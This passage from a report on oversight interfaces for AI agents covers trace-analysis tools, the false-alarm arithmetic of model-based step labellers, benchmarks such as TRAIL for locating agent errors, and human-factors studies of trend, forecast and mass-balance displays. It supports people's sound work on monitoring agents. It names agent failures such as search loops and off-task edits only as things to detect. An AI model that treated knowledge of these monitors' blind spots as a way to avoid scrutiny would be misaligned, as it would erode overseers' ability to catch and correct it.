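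Dividing by tokens relates progress to cost, but it doesn't reveal when an agent has frozen. A frozen agent uses no tokens, so the ratio of tests gained to tokens used over the whole run doesn't change. Time is the only one of these denominators that keeps increasing after the agent freezes.

### Patterns that fixed rules can find

Software can sort much of the text in a trace without interpreting it. Agent ATO, which Kawamoto, Higo and Kula describe in *A Time-Based Visualization for Agent-Based Codebase Interactions*, does this for coding agents by matching the commands in a log against a list. A command that searches for files counts as discovery, one that prints a file counts as reading, and similar rules cover writing and execution. The tool draws a timeline for each kind of activity. Below the timelines, it plots the tokens in each interaction, separating what the model wrote from what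 its tools returned.

Kawamoto and colleagues ran the same agent ten times on each of two real bug reports. On the first bug, they compared two attempts that took a similar approach to the repair. The agent repeatedly ran tests after its edits in one attempt, but edited several times without running any in the other. On the second bug, two attempts used many tokens, one because the agent deliberated at length over competing repairs and the other because it read very large files.

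The same split would help with the invented run. If the 250,000 tokens in the last interval came from reading files, the overseer could tell the agent to read only the parts it needs. If they came from deliberation, the overseer might do better to tell the agent which repair to try.

The rules are crude in places. Installing a software package counts as "execution", just as running a test does, so a mark after an edit doesn't prove that the agent checked its work. Kawamoto and colleagues had to open the entries to confirm that they were tests. Their evidence consists of these case studies, and they haven't yet measured whether the tool saves anyone effort.

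TraceProbe has rules for detecting patterns that span several actions. It reports a "search loop" when an agent searches or reads files at least ten times in a row without editing anything or running a check. It reports "re-read churn" when an agent reads the same file at least three times within ten actions without editing it in between. Because the rules are exact, an overseer can verify a reported pattern by looking at the steps.

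A search loop is only a weak sign that a run will fail. Shu and colleagues found search loops in 56% of failed runs and 41% of successful ones. From their counts, about 34% of runs with a search loop failed, compared with 27% of all runs. This small difference may partly reflect task difficulty, since loops appeared in 68% of runs on the hardest tasks and 34% on the easiest.

Ending a run without a final round of checks, a plausible warning sign, was slightly more common in successful runs (63%) than in failed ones (58%). A designer should therefore test a rule on past runs before giving it a warning colour. The thresholds may also need adjusting, since the share of runs with a search loop rose from 45% to 65% when Shu and colleagues applied the same rules to a harder set of tasks.

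### Labels that need a model

Rules like these can't detect whether a step serves the task. If an agent assigned to fix a login page starts rewriting the payment code, it may be off task, or it may have found the cause of the fault. To compute "share of steps off task" or "minutes since the agent got stuck", a tool usually needs a language model to read and label each step, so the resulting figure reflects the model's labelling errors as well as the agent's mistakes.

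Suppose an agent has taken 1,000 steps and ten of them are bad. A labeller that catches 90% of bad steps (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of good ones (its false-alarm rate) will flag nine of the ten bad steps and about 50 of the 990 good ones. An overseer who checks all of these roughly 59 flags will find that about 50 are mistakes.

In general, if p is the share of steps that are bad (the base rate), r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is:

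pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

With these figures, about 15% of the flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%. Raising the recall to 100% would barely help, because it would add only one correct flag.

False alarms also obscure trends. If the number of bad steps doubles to 20, the expected number of flags rises only from about 59 to 67, or about 15%. Software can correct for this by subtracting the false alarms it expects. For F flags in N steps, the estimated number of bad steps is (F − fN) / (r − f), which gives the correct answer of ten in the original example. But the number of false alarms varies by chance, typically by about seven either way, so the estimate of ten would have a typical error of eight.

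Averaging over several steps helps detect conditions that last, such as being stuck, but not single-step events, such as deleting a database. If a display showed "stuck" only when the labeller had flagged three of the last five steps, the false-alarm rate would drop from 5% to about 0.1%, and it would still catch 99% of lasting problems. As with longer windows, this adds a delay, here of at least three steps.

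That calculation assumes that the labeller's mistakes on different steps are independent, and they may not be. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) had a model judge each run three times and took the majority verdict, which cost more and brought no measurable improvement. The experiment repeated verdicts on the same run and did not test neighbouring steps, but a model that misreads one step could well misread the next in the same way.

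Mohammadi's main experiment shows why recall alone is a poor guide. It used 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones from a simulated customer-support desk. Software created the faulty runs by inserting known faults into correct ones. One small model caught 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged every clean run.

A larger model that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply caught 61% of the faulty runs and flagged 33% of the clean ones. If one run in 20 were faulty, only 9% of its flags would be right. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught 86% of the faulty runs and flagged no clean ones. But because the test included only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, and then only 55% of the flags would be right at the same fault rate.

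Inserting faults also makes it easier to measure a labeller's recall. If one step in 100 is bad, a person who checks 100 random steps can expect to find only one bad step, which is far too few to estimate recall. Inserted faults supply plenty of bad steps, and the original run serves as a comparison. Some of Mohammadi's faults left the final reply unchanged, so the model given only the reply read the same text in both versions. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the same share of the matching clean runs, so it was not detecting the faults. Invented faults may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents really commit.

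### How well models find errors in traces

The standard test on real mistakes is *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, May 2025), a benchmark of 148 traces. Most came from GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, and the rest from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. Human experts marked 841 errors, recording the type of each one and the span where it occurred. A span is one recorded unit of activity, such as a model's response or a tool call. Marking and verifying each trace took almost two hours, which explains the appeal of automating the job.

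The researchers then gave whole traces to language models and asked for the same information. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right 18% of the time on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench. Accuracy fell as traces got longer, and some traces were too long for the models to process.

Newer results are better, but they depend heavily on the method. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the whole trace at once, then had it judge one span at a time. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, October 2026) tested Sauron, a system that searches the trace for evidence about each type of error and checks every claim against the original record before accepting it.

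| Source | Method | GAIA: location | GAIA: location and type | SWE-bench: location | SWE-bench: location and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 55% | 18% | 24% | 5% |
| Madvil and colleagues | GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29% | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| Madvil and colleagues | GPT-5.4, span by span | 82% | 62% | 86% | 64% |
| Sanayei and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, whole trace | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
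| Sanayei and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol in Sauron | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |

The table doesn't show that the span-by-span method beats Sauron, because the two papers define location accuracy differently. Madvil and colleagues define it as the share of flagged spans that contain an error, while Sanayei and colleagues define it as the share of erroneous spans that the system finds. A judge that flags only the most obvious errors could score very well on the first measure and badly on the second. Comparisons within each paper are sound, and in both papers, breaking the job into smaller checks worked much better than having the model read everything at once.

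Neither measure is the false-alarm rate that the base-rate formula needs. TRAIL also has an unusually high error rate. About 29% of its spans contain at least one error, partly because Deshpande and colleagues added constraints to the software tasks to provoke mistakes. At that base rate, 88% of the flags from the labeller with 90% recall and 5% false alarms would be correct, compared with 15% when one step in 100 is bad. A tool that does well on TRAIL could therefore still give an overseer far more false alarms than correct flags when the agent makes few mistakes.

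How often real agents make errors depends on the task and on what counts as an error. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports at least one error in 68% of 2,790 traces from research agents. That is a rate per run, so it doesn't imply that most steps were bad. If each step independently had a 1% chance of being bad, about 63% of 100-step runs would contain at least one bad step.

Sanayei and colleagues do give a false-alarm rate for a separate test, in which they inserted faults into the runs of a personal-assistant agent. Sauron caught 97% of the faulty runs and flagged 2% of the matching clean ones. This is far better than the imaginary labeller, but if one run in 100 were faulty, about two-thirds of Sauron's flags would still be wrong. Its results on real software traces contrast with these, which is a reason to be careful with figures from inserted faults. Checking the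 TRAIL traces thoroughly cost $841, or nearly $6 each. That may be fine for a review afterwards, but it would add up quickly if the system repeated the check every ten minutes.

Some of the apparent mistakes come from inconsistent labels in the benchmark. Madvil and colleagues found a trace in which an agent made the same malformed tool call several times, and the human experts placed the error in the tool's span in some steps and in the model's span in others. In another trace, the agent skipped a search it was supposed to make and answered from memory, and the experts labelled this as both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance". If trained people can't separate these categories, a chart of "off-task steps" needs a written definition and some examples next to it.

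Any labeller is also worth comparing with a trivial rule. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a judge based on GPT-4o, by then an old model, on 143 of the TRAIL traces. The judge came within two steps of the error in 18% of them but never found the exact step. Always guessing the middle of the trace was exactly right in 10% of the GAIA traces and 3% of the software ones.

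### Scores and segments

Some tools use models to summarise longer stretches of a run. *AgentLens* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), built for simulations with many agents, divides an agent's history into phases. A language model first writes a short description of what the agent is doing at each moment. A second model converts each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for descriptions with similar meanings. The software then slides a pair of adjacent windows along the sequence and measures how much their contents differ. It starts a new phase wherever the difference peaks.

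In one example, Lu and colleagues reduced 4,000 moments in the life of a simulated writer to five phases, including "sleep and plan" and "dedicated writing". Applied to a coding agent, the method could show when the agent stopped editing and began searching. But it finds changes of subject without showing whether they are good or bad. The interface also divides each history into a preset number of phases, ten in the researchers' tests, so an agent that had done the same thing all day would still appear to have gone through ten. And because the method compares a window of activity before each moment with one after it, a live display couldn't mark a change until the later window had filled.

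*AgentDiagnose* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a model to score traces of web-browsing agents on five qualities, such as how well the agent broke the task into parts and how well it checked its own work. On 30 traces, the scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was highest for breaking down the task (0.78) and lowest for backtracking and exploration (0.39).

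Backtracking is the quality closest to what an overseer means by "stuck", so the low figure is discouraging. A much simpler view in the same tool may serve better. It draws each web page the agent visited as a coloured block on a timeline, with a dot for each action there. In one failed run that Ou and colleagues show, the blocks alternate between a login page and a search page, so the agent's loop is visible from the page addresses alone.

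## Choosing between a number, an arrow, a graph and a forecast

A designer can show a computed change as a signed number, an arrow, a line graph, a marker beside the current reading or a forecast of the time left. These forms differ mainly in how much the overseer still has to work out.

At minute 50, the invented coding agent has used 950,000 of its 1,500,000 tokens, including 250,000 in the last ten minutes. Its overseer is about to go into a half-hour meeting and wants to know whether the budget will last until the meeting ends.

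| Form | On the screen | What the overseer must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Signed number | +250,000 tokens in 10 minutes | How many tokens are left, how long they will last at this rate, and whether the rate is changing |
| Arrow | An upward arrow beside "tokens per minute" | How high the rate is, how fast it is rising and how long the budget will last |
| Line graph | Tokens used since the start, with a line at 1,500,000 | Where the curve will meet the line |
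| Marker for a past value | A bar filled to 950,000, with a tick at 700,000 for ten minutes ago | How many gaps of that size fit before the limit, and how long they will take |
| Marker for a predicted value | The same bar, with a tick at 1,200,000 for ten minutes ahead | The same, unless the tick is already past the limit |
| Time to limit | 16 to 22 minutes left | Whether to believe it |

Only the forecast in the last row answers this overseer's question without arithmetic. But it depends heavily on assumptions about future spending, and it answers only that one question. An overseer can see when the spending began to climb on the graph, but not on the forecast.

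### Numbers and graphs

Anaesthetists have to notice slow changes in several vital signs at once, so their work is a good setting for comparing numbers with graphs. Kennedy, Merry and colleagues (2009), in *The influence of various graphical and numeric trend display formats*, ran five related simulations in which anaesthetists from two hospitals indicated when they first noticed a change in each variable. They noticed changes sooner with a graph of past values than with a numeric display, but not when both displays held the same number of data points. Accuracy was no better with graphs in either case.

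This suggests that a graph's advantage comes largely from fitting more history into the same space. For the coding agent's test results, the row of numbers "40, 52, 60, 64, 66, 66" may work as well as a line through six points. But software might record token use every few seconds, and a graph of a thousand readings is easier to read than a row of a thousand numbers.

Kennedy and colleagues also found that anaesthetists took longer to notice changes when the screen held more variables or when the graphs were shorter. A dashboard with a tiny graph for each of 20 agents may therefore make changes slower to notice. The graph's scale also affects how visible a change is. On a graph 100 pixels tall that runs up to 1,500,000 tokens, the coding agent's rise over its last ten minutes takes up about 17 pixels. If all agents share the same scale and one has a budget of ten million tokens, the same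 rise takes up less than three pixels.

Even with a large graph, the viewer has to judge the rate of change from the slope. Yin, Pang and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System*, tested whether showing the rate explicitly helps. University undergraduates performed a simulated control task using trend graphs with an added cue for the rate of change, either a number or a line shape. The cues improved performance, especially the line shape.

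One plausible reason is that people can compare two slopes at a glance, while a number such as "25,000 a minute" means little until they compare it with something else. A designer could draw two short lines on the token graph, one showing the current rate of token use and the other showing the rate that would use up the budget exactly when the meeting ends. The second rate is about 18,000 tokens a minute, so the overseer would see that the current line is steeper without doing any division. But the participants were students, and Yin and colleagues regarded the work as a first step towards using such cues in industry.

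Hospital tests of larger displays suggest the same conclusion, though they are harder to interpret. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine*, a review of experimental patient monitors, describes two displays by Görges and colleagues that showed 12 hours of each vital sign against its target range. Sixteen intensive-care nurses used them to decide which of two patients needed attention first, and were faster and more accurate than with a commercial monitor and separate drug pumps. Fifteen doctors also did better with the new displays. However, the new displays put the pump information on the same screen as the vital signs, which could account for some of the improvement.

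In another test in the review, by Drews and Doig, 21 nurses had eight-hour trend graphs and 21 had only current numbers. The nurses with the graphs interpreted the patient's condition about 30% faster overall. This test comes closer to comparing a history with current values, but the display with the graphs also had a coloured shape that combined heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level.

The review also mentions that most commercial monitors can already show trends, but that critical care staff seldom use the function. An overseer may be just as unlikely to open a graph hidden behind a menu. If a decision regularly depends on the history, the graph should be on the main screen.

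### Arrows and triangles

An arrow, like the one the Navy's designers put beside each contact's altitude, takes very little space and doesn't require the viewer to read a scale. Two experiments with anaesthetists suggest that such cues help people notice a change but don't necessarily help them explain it.

*Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes the more encouraging study. Tappan and colleagues added a triangle between each vital sign's waveform and its number on an ordinary patient monitor. The triangle appeared when software estimated the probability of a change at more than 25%, and it grew as the probability rose. With the triangles, 22 anaesthetists and trainees noticed changes about 14 seconds sooner on average and missed 11.2% of events, compared with 18.8% without them. Because the monitors were otherwise identical, this is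 unusually clean evidence that a cue about change helps. The review cautions that the triangles' usefulness depends on the algorithm that controls them, and that staff who think the algorithm is inaccurate may find them frustrating.

*Visual metaphors on anaesthesia monitors do not improve anaesthetists' performance* (van Amsterdam, Cnossen and colleagues, 2013) found that arrows emphasising the direction of change in vital signs made no difference to the speed or accuracy of diagnosis. Thirty-two anaesthetists and trainees viewed screenshots of monitors during ten different complications and were asked for a diagnosis and a treatment. One type of monitor represented the vital signs as rectangles, and another added arrows to the rectangles. Participants misidentified 40% of the complications, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

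The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast. Tappan's participants had to catch a change as it happened. The screenshots were static, and the current values alone were enough to identify every complication, so an arrow could add little. An arrow would also add little for an overseer who already knows that an agent is in trouble and has to work out why.

An arrow belongs beside the rate of token use, where it would show whether the rate is rising or falling. The total number of tokens used can only rise, so an arrow beside it would always point up.

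In the coding example, flaky tests also added noise, giving the difference between two readings a typical error of about 1.4 tests. An arrow that responded to every difference would often flip between up and down while the program stayed the same. Requiring a change of at least three tests would remove most of these false arrows but would also miss small real changes. The overseer should be able to look up the threshold.

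An arrow shows which way a number is moving, but not whether the change is good. An increase in passing tests is good, while an increase in spending is bad. For some quantities, whether a change is good depends on the starting value. If an agent normally makes 30 tool calls in ten minutes, a fall from 60 to 40 brings it back toward normal, but a fall from 20 to 5 may mean that it has frozen.

### Trend icons

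The trend icons that Smallman and Cook developed for control rooms deal with this last problem. Each icon combines several facts about one reading. A bar shows how far the reading is above or below normal, and a triangle shows which way it is heading. The icon has a bold outline if the reading is getting worse. Its fill is grey at first and turns yellow or red when the reading reaches an alarm state. A supervisor can zoom in from the icon to the underlying trend graph.

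The bold outline is the important part of the icon because it shows that a reading is getting worse. To tell this from a graph, a supervisor has to combine the reading's direction with its position relative to normal, and repeat that judgement for each of the 24 graphs on a screen. Icons let the supervisor look for bold outlines instead.

Smallman and Cook introduced the icons without reporting a test of them, but controlled tests followed. In one, the icons' developers compared them with digital values and trend graphs while participants monitored 4, 12 or 24 readings for emerging problems. With the values and the graphs, participants usually caught a problem only after it had become critical. With the icons, they caught more problems before that point, and the developers estimated that a person could effectively oversee about five times as many readings. The graphs contained everything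 needed to spot a worsening trend, so the result suggests that including the information isn't enough if people have to hunt for it.

A later experiment by the developers more closely resembled overseeing agents. Twenty-four students acted as supervisors of robot vacuum cleaners, with 24 indicators showing the robots' energy use. They had to find the robot closest to its limit and the one that would cross its limit next, and rank the next three to cross. Every display was a still picture, as if the supervisor had just looked up from other work.

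Participants were more accurate with the icons than with plain trend graphs in all three tasks. The developers then added a forecast, using software that fitted a straight line to each robot's last ten readings and gave darker shading to robots due to cross a limit sooner. Icons with the forecast did better than the original icons on almost every measure. When the graphs had both the forecast and a bar for the current deviation, participants were faster and more accurate in every task than with plain graphs, and did better than with the original icons at picking the second and third robots in the ranking. With the forecast icons, participants were still faster than with the improved graphs at finding the next robot to cross a limit, and a larger number of emerging problems affected that task less. They also chose the first robot in the ranking more accurately.

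So a graph can do nearly as well as an icon if it draws attention to the readings that are getting worse. Trend graphs are also familiar and easy for teams building agent tools to add, while people would have to learn a new set of icons.

The experiment's design strongly favoured the forecast, though. Each emerging problem was a steady drift, and the developers set the correct answers by fitting straight lines, which is also how the forecast worked. The icons need a definition of "normal", which process engineers can usually supply. For an agent, normal varies so much with the model and the task that a bold outline could easily be wrong.

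### A marker five seconds ahead

Straight-line forecasts are less helpful when a reading starts to change faster or slower. Anna Trujillo, a researcher at NASA, studied this problem with airline pilots. Her work was prompted partly by Eastern Airlines Flight 855, whose three engines leaked oil because of missing O-rings. After the crew shut down one engine, the oil in the other two fell for 15 to 20 minutes before either low-oil alert went off. If the crew had known the alerts were coming, they might have saved those engines for the landing.

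Trujillo (1994), in *Effects of Historical and Predictive Information on Ability of Transport Pilot*, asked 18 airline pilots to estimate how long a moving reading would take to set off an alert. They watched a round dial for five or ten seconds. Then the dial disappeared, always with the pointer 50 units short of the alert range, and they chose a time between 10 and 120 seconds, in steps of ten. The true answer was between 20 and 80 seconds, although the pilots didn't know that. Each pilot did 24 trials with each of three dials:

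- a standard dial, which showed only the current value
- a history dial, which also marked the value five seconds earlier
- a predictive dial, which also marked the value five seconds ahead.

The pilots clearly preferred the predictive dial, giving it an average rating of 2.17 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 0.56 for the history dial and 0 for the standard one. They also felt more confident with it and thought it took less effort. But their answers were slightly more accurate with the standard dial, with an average error of 18 seconds, compared with 20 for the predictive dial and 21 for the history dial. The standard dial's advantage was statistically significant, though the type of dial accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the errors and had no significant effect on how quickly the pilots answered.

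The shape of the change mattered much more. The average error was 13 seconds when the reading moved at a constant rate, 19 when it slowed down throughout and 26 when it sped up and then slowed down.

The predictive marker probably didn't help because it predicted only five seconds ahead, while the alerts were 20 to 80 seconds away. Pilots still had to do most of the extrapolation themselves. Most said they estimated the gap between the pointer and the marker, worked out how many of those gaps would fit into the remaining 50 units, and multiplied by five seconds. They then added some time if the pointer seemed to be slowing.

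This method magnifies small mistakes. If the gap is five units, ten gaps fit into the remaining 50 units and the alert is 50 seconds away. A pilot who misjudges the gap as four units will estimate about 63 seconds.

The method also goes wrong when the rate changes, even if the marker is perfectly accurate. In Trujillo's slowing trials, the reading followed the square root of time. If such a reading has risen by 50 units in ten seconds and has another 50 to go, it will need 30 more seconds, because doubling the rise takes four times as long. The predictive marker shows that the reading will rise by about 11 units in the next five seconds, so the method gives 22 seconds. The history marker shows a gap of about 15 units, which gives 17 seconds.

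The pilots allowed for the slowing, but not enough. In the trials where the reading slowed throughout, their estimates were on average 12 seconds longer than a constant rate would imply, but still about five seconds too short. In the trials where it sped up first, their estimates were 20 seconds longer than a constant rate would imply, but still 22 seconds too short.

The short horizon can explain why the markers didn't help, but not why the pilots did slightly better without them. Trujillo suggests that the markers led the pilots to do mental arithmetic, whereas with the standard dial they judged the movement by eye. Most couldn't explain how they had estimated the time with the standard dial. The markers may also have been distracting, or the pilots may have been used to standard dials.

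The experiment left out the situation in which the marker would be most useful. To avoid giving the predictive dial an unfair advantage, Trujillo kept its marker out of the alert range in every trial. In an aircraft, a pilot who saw the marker cross into the red would not need to do any arithmetic. The pilots seem to have understood this, as most wanted the marker to show a point more than five seconds ahead, and their average preference was about ten. Two wanted the display to give the time until the alert, because they worried that estimating it would make them fixate on one dial. None of the dials showed that time, so the results count against a forecast with too short a horizon rather than against forecasts in general.

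For the overseer going into a half-hour meeting, the marker on the token bar should therefore show the predicted total at the end of the meeting. At 25,000 tokens a minute, the agent would use another 750,000 by then, for a total of 1,700,000. The overseer would see at a glance that this is well past the limit.

### Alarms predicted in advance

Researchers have tried longer forecasts in process control, where operators often read live values from a schematic, a diagram of the plant's equipment. *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface* (Yin, Wickens and colleagues, 2015) studied predictive displays for such diagrams. *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies* (Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues) tested Early Warning, a system that lists upcoming alarms and estimates when each will go off.

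The 61 participants, all chemical engineering students, monitored a simulated distillation unit with 23 measured variables. In each task, a fault such as a failing pump or a loss of feed set off a series of alarms. The students had to choose the cause from a list as soon as they felt ready. Each student did two scored tasks with Early Warning and two without it. In both conditions, they could see current values and open a short trend graph of any variable.

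Early Warning gave students an average of 28 seconds' notice of each alarm, and they used some of this time. In the pump task, for example, 17 of the 31 students with Early Warning opened the graph for the first variable to set off an alarm, eight of them before the alarm sounded. Students submitted a diagnosis after an average of 124 seconds with Early Warning and 144 seconds without it, a statistically significant difference.

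Early Warning did not make the students' diagnoses more accurate. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong answer that identified the right part of the unit earned half a point. The average score was 0.65 with Early Warning and 0.70 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Adhitya and colleagues suggest this is because Early Warning gave students the same information, only sooner. A list of alarms shows what is about to go wrong but not the cause.

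The weakest students may even have done worse with Early Warning. Among the 20 with the lowest total scores, the average fell from 0.46 without it to 0.29 with it, while the 21 strongest scored 0.94 either way. A larger share of the weaker students' clicks were on relevant variables when they had Early Warning, so they were looking at the right variables but drawing the wrong conclusions. This finding needs caution because Adhitya and colleagues formed the groups after the experiment, using the same scores that they then compared, and don't report whether the fall was statistically significant.

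If the pattern holds for agents, a forecast will help overseers step in sooner, but they will need other information to decide what to do. "Budget runs out in 16 minutes" doesn't show what the coding agent is using its tokens for, so the forecast should appear with information about the cause, such as a breakdown of token use by activity.

*Using Visual Patient to Show Vital Sign Predictions* (2023) tested a display that draws a patient's vital signs as pictures and shows predicted changes as blank shapes with dashed borders. Care providers correctly identified more than 90% of the predicted conditions, such as low oxygen, but got fewer right when they also had to identify each condition's urgency from the picture. The researchers plan to either improve how the pictures show urgency or leave it out. Plain text such as "about 20 minutes" is probably safer for an overseer who needs to know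 how soon a predicted change will happen.

### Matching the form to the decision

The experiments suggest that an interface should show the quantity the decision uses, in a form that needs no further calculation, with its window and uncertainty visible. No experiment has tested this whole rule, and none of these involved people overseeing real AI agents. The best evidence for removing the calculation comes from Trujillo's pilots, who had an accurate marker but still had to do the hardest step themselves.

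The table applies the rule to the coding agent at minute 50. For the third question, suppose the overseer told the agent at minute 40 to stop reading whole files.

| The overseer's question | Quantity it uses | A suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| Can I leave the agent alone for half an hour? | Time until the budget runs out | "16 to 22 minutes left, based on the last half hour" |
| Has it stopped making progress? | Newly passing tests, over a short and a long window | "0 in the last 10 minutes, +26 in 50 minutes" |
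| Did my last instruction reduce its spending? | Direction of the spending rate since the instruction | An arrow beside the rate, labelled "since minute 40" |
| When did the trouble start? | The shape of the whole run | Line graphs of tests and tokens on the same time axis |
| Which of my 20 agents should I open first? | How soon each one will reach a limit | A list sorted by time left, or icons that stand out when a run is getting worse |

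The experiments provide the least support for the part of the rule about uncertainty, because their forecasts were almost always right. Trujillo's marker showed exactly where the pointer would be. All 19 alarms that Early Warning predicted in the scored tasks went off. The robot vacuums' energy use drifted in straight lines, as the forecast assumed. The experiments therefore don't show how people react to a forecast that is often wrong. Forecasts for agents will often be wrong, because an agent can change what it is doing at any moment. Two of Trujillo's pilots disliked the predictive dial because they weren't sure they could trust it, even though nobody had told them anything about its accuracy.

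A range is a simple way to show the uncertainty. From "16 to 22 minutes", the overseer can see that the agent will probably run out of budget during the meeting and that planning around an exact minute would be unwise. The interface should show the assumptions behind the range, which here are that spending either stays level or keeps growing by a quarter every ten minutes. The range is not a guarantee, because the agent could open an enormous file and use up the budget in five minutes.

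Sometimes any forecast would be misleading. The coding agent has four tests left to fix. It fixed two in the last 20 minutes, and at that rate it would finish in 40 minutes. But it fixed none in the last ten minutes, which would suggest that it will never finish. A finishing time averaged from these two estimates would be made up. It would be better to show "no newly passing tests for 10 minutes" next to the graph.

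## Combining several readings into one value

The displays in the last section mostly follow one reading over time. Some faults leave every reading and trend looking normal, and an overseer can find them only by comparing different readings.

Suppose water flows into a tank through one pipe and out through another. Each reading has an alarm that goes off if the value gets too high or too low.

| Reading | 12:00 | 12:30 | Alarm goes off |
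|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 10 litres a minute | 10 litres a minute | Below 8 or above 12 |
| Outflow | 8 litres a minute | 8 litres a minute | Below 6 or above 10 |
| Stored volume | 500 litres | 530 litres | Below 300 or above 700 |

In half an hour, 300 litres flowed into the tank and 240 flowed out, so it should have gained 60 litres. It gained only 30, which suggests that it is leaking a litre a minute. Yet no reading has reached an alarm limit, and the volume's trend looks healthy because a tank that receives more water than it releases should be filling up.

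Engineers call this check a mass balance. With V₁ for the earlier volume and V₂ for the later one, and with steady flows, the calculation is:

missing volume = (inflow − outflow) × time − (V₂ − V₁)

If water has no other way in or out and the instruments are right, the answer is zero, whatever the individual readings are. A different answer means something is unaccounted for but doesn't identify what. An inflow meter reading one litre a minute too high, or an outflow meter reading one litre a minute too low, would produce the same 30 missing litres. To tell these apart, an operator needs the component readings and may also need to check under the tank for a leak.

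### Showing the relations that govern a system

Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, proposed building displays around relations like this one. They objected to the usual control room, where each sensor has its own dial. Operators have to know which readings belong together, remember the rule that connects them and do the arithmetic. During a fault, they may be unable to work out what they need from the dials.

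To show how awkward it is to work from separate readings, Vicente and Rasmussen imagine someone tying a pair of shoelaces by typing commands to two robot arms. The person can't see the shoe and has only 15 meters, which display the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. A broken lace would be very hard to notice, even though the meters track every object.

Their alternative is called ecological interface design. The designer describes the system at several levels, from its purposes down to its physical parts, and makes the relations within and between the levels visible. Vicente and Rasmussen demonstrated it on DURESS, a simulated plant with two water tanks. The operator uses six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one tank at 40°C and the other at 20°C while meeting the demand for water from each. The display has two levels between the purposes at the top and the valves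 at the bottom, one for the conservation of mass and energy and one for the flows of water and heat.

The graphic for the mass balance has a bar along the top for inflow, a bar along the bottom for outflow and a scale up the side for volume. A line joins the ends of the two bars. If the bottom bar is longer, the shape looks like a funnel with a wide outlet, which shows that the volume should be falling. If the bars are equal, the line is vertical and the volume should stay the same. For the leaking tank above, the line would slope the other way because the volume should be rising by two litres a minute. An operator who saw the volume rising by only one litre a minute would know that something was wrong.

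A second graphic connects temperature to the energy and volume of water in the tank, following the equation:

temperature = energy / (volume × density × specific heat)

The specific heat is the energy needed to warm a given mass of water by one degree. These connections help an operator trace a fault, such as an unexpected drift in the temperature of one tank. If the tank's volume has changed, the operator should look at the flows of water. If it hasn't, the problem is in the energy balance, and the operator can check whether the heat coming in or the heat going out has changed. The display separates the incoming heat into the heater's share and the share that arrives with the water.

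Ecological interfaces don't share a standard appearance. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), an essay by one of the approach's developers, calls its title question impossible to answer because the term refers to a process for exploring a field of work. The designer of an agent dashboard therefore has to find out which quantities ought to agree in an agent's work, rather than copy the funnel.

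### Experiments with component and functional values

*Memory recall in a process control system* (Vicente, 1992) compared two displays of DURESS. One showed 16 values, mainly component settings and the volume, temperature and demand for each tank. The other added 18 functional values, such as flows and stored energy, along with the balance graphics.

The participants were 24 graduate students. Half were engineers who had studied thermodynamics or similar subjects, and half had never enrolled in a science or engineering degree. They watched 25- to 30-second sequences. Some showed normal operation, and some contained a fault, such as a leak or a blocked valve. For a third type, Vicente had combined recordings from different sequences, so the values didn't obey the laws of physics. After each sequence the screen went blank, and participants estimated the final value of all 34 variables and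 explained what had happened.

Diagnosis was clearly better with the fuller display. Eleven of the 12 engineers identified the exact type of event more often with it, and none did worse. Among the other students, seven did better and four did worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Vicente's statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the engineers benefited more than the other students. If they did, a display of relations may mainly help people who already understand why the quantities should agree.

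Participants remembered the component readings less accurately when the display included the extra values, probably because they had twice as many values to watch.

In the memory test, the values that participants recalled with the fuller display fitted together well after realistic sequences and badly after physically impossible ones, as they should have. With components alone, the recalled values fitted together equally well in both cases. This is partly because participants had to work out the 18 missing values themselves, and values worked out from the rules for normal operation will always agree. An operator who fills gaps this way can form a consistent picture of a plant that isn't behaving normally.

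Vicente's participants only watched the system. Pawlak and Vicente later found that people detected faults faster and diagnosed them better when the display included functional values. Their work also showed that the display needed more history. The funnel shows how the volume should be changing now, but the operator needs earlier values to compare this with how it has changed.

A graph of the missing volume would show this history for the tank in the example. A steady climb of one litre a minute would suggest a leak or a badly adjusted meter, while a single jump of 30 litres might mean that someone had drained water for a test.

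### Licensed crews in a reactor simulator

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports the strongest test with professionals. Six licensed crews used a full simulator of the boiling-water reactor plant where they worked. Only the turbine-side operators had the new displays, so the results concern them.

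Each operator used three kinds of display:

- a computer version of the plant's original wall panels, with readings placed on a diagram of the equipment
- an improved version that added some graphics combining several readings, and small trend graphs chosen by experts
- an ecological display.

Plant procedures covered the faults in half of the scenarios. Lau and colleagues scored the periods before and after the first alarm separately. A process expert watched the operators and awarded points using a list of desirable actions prepared in advance.

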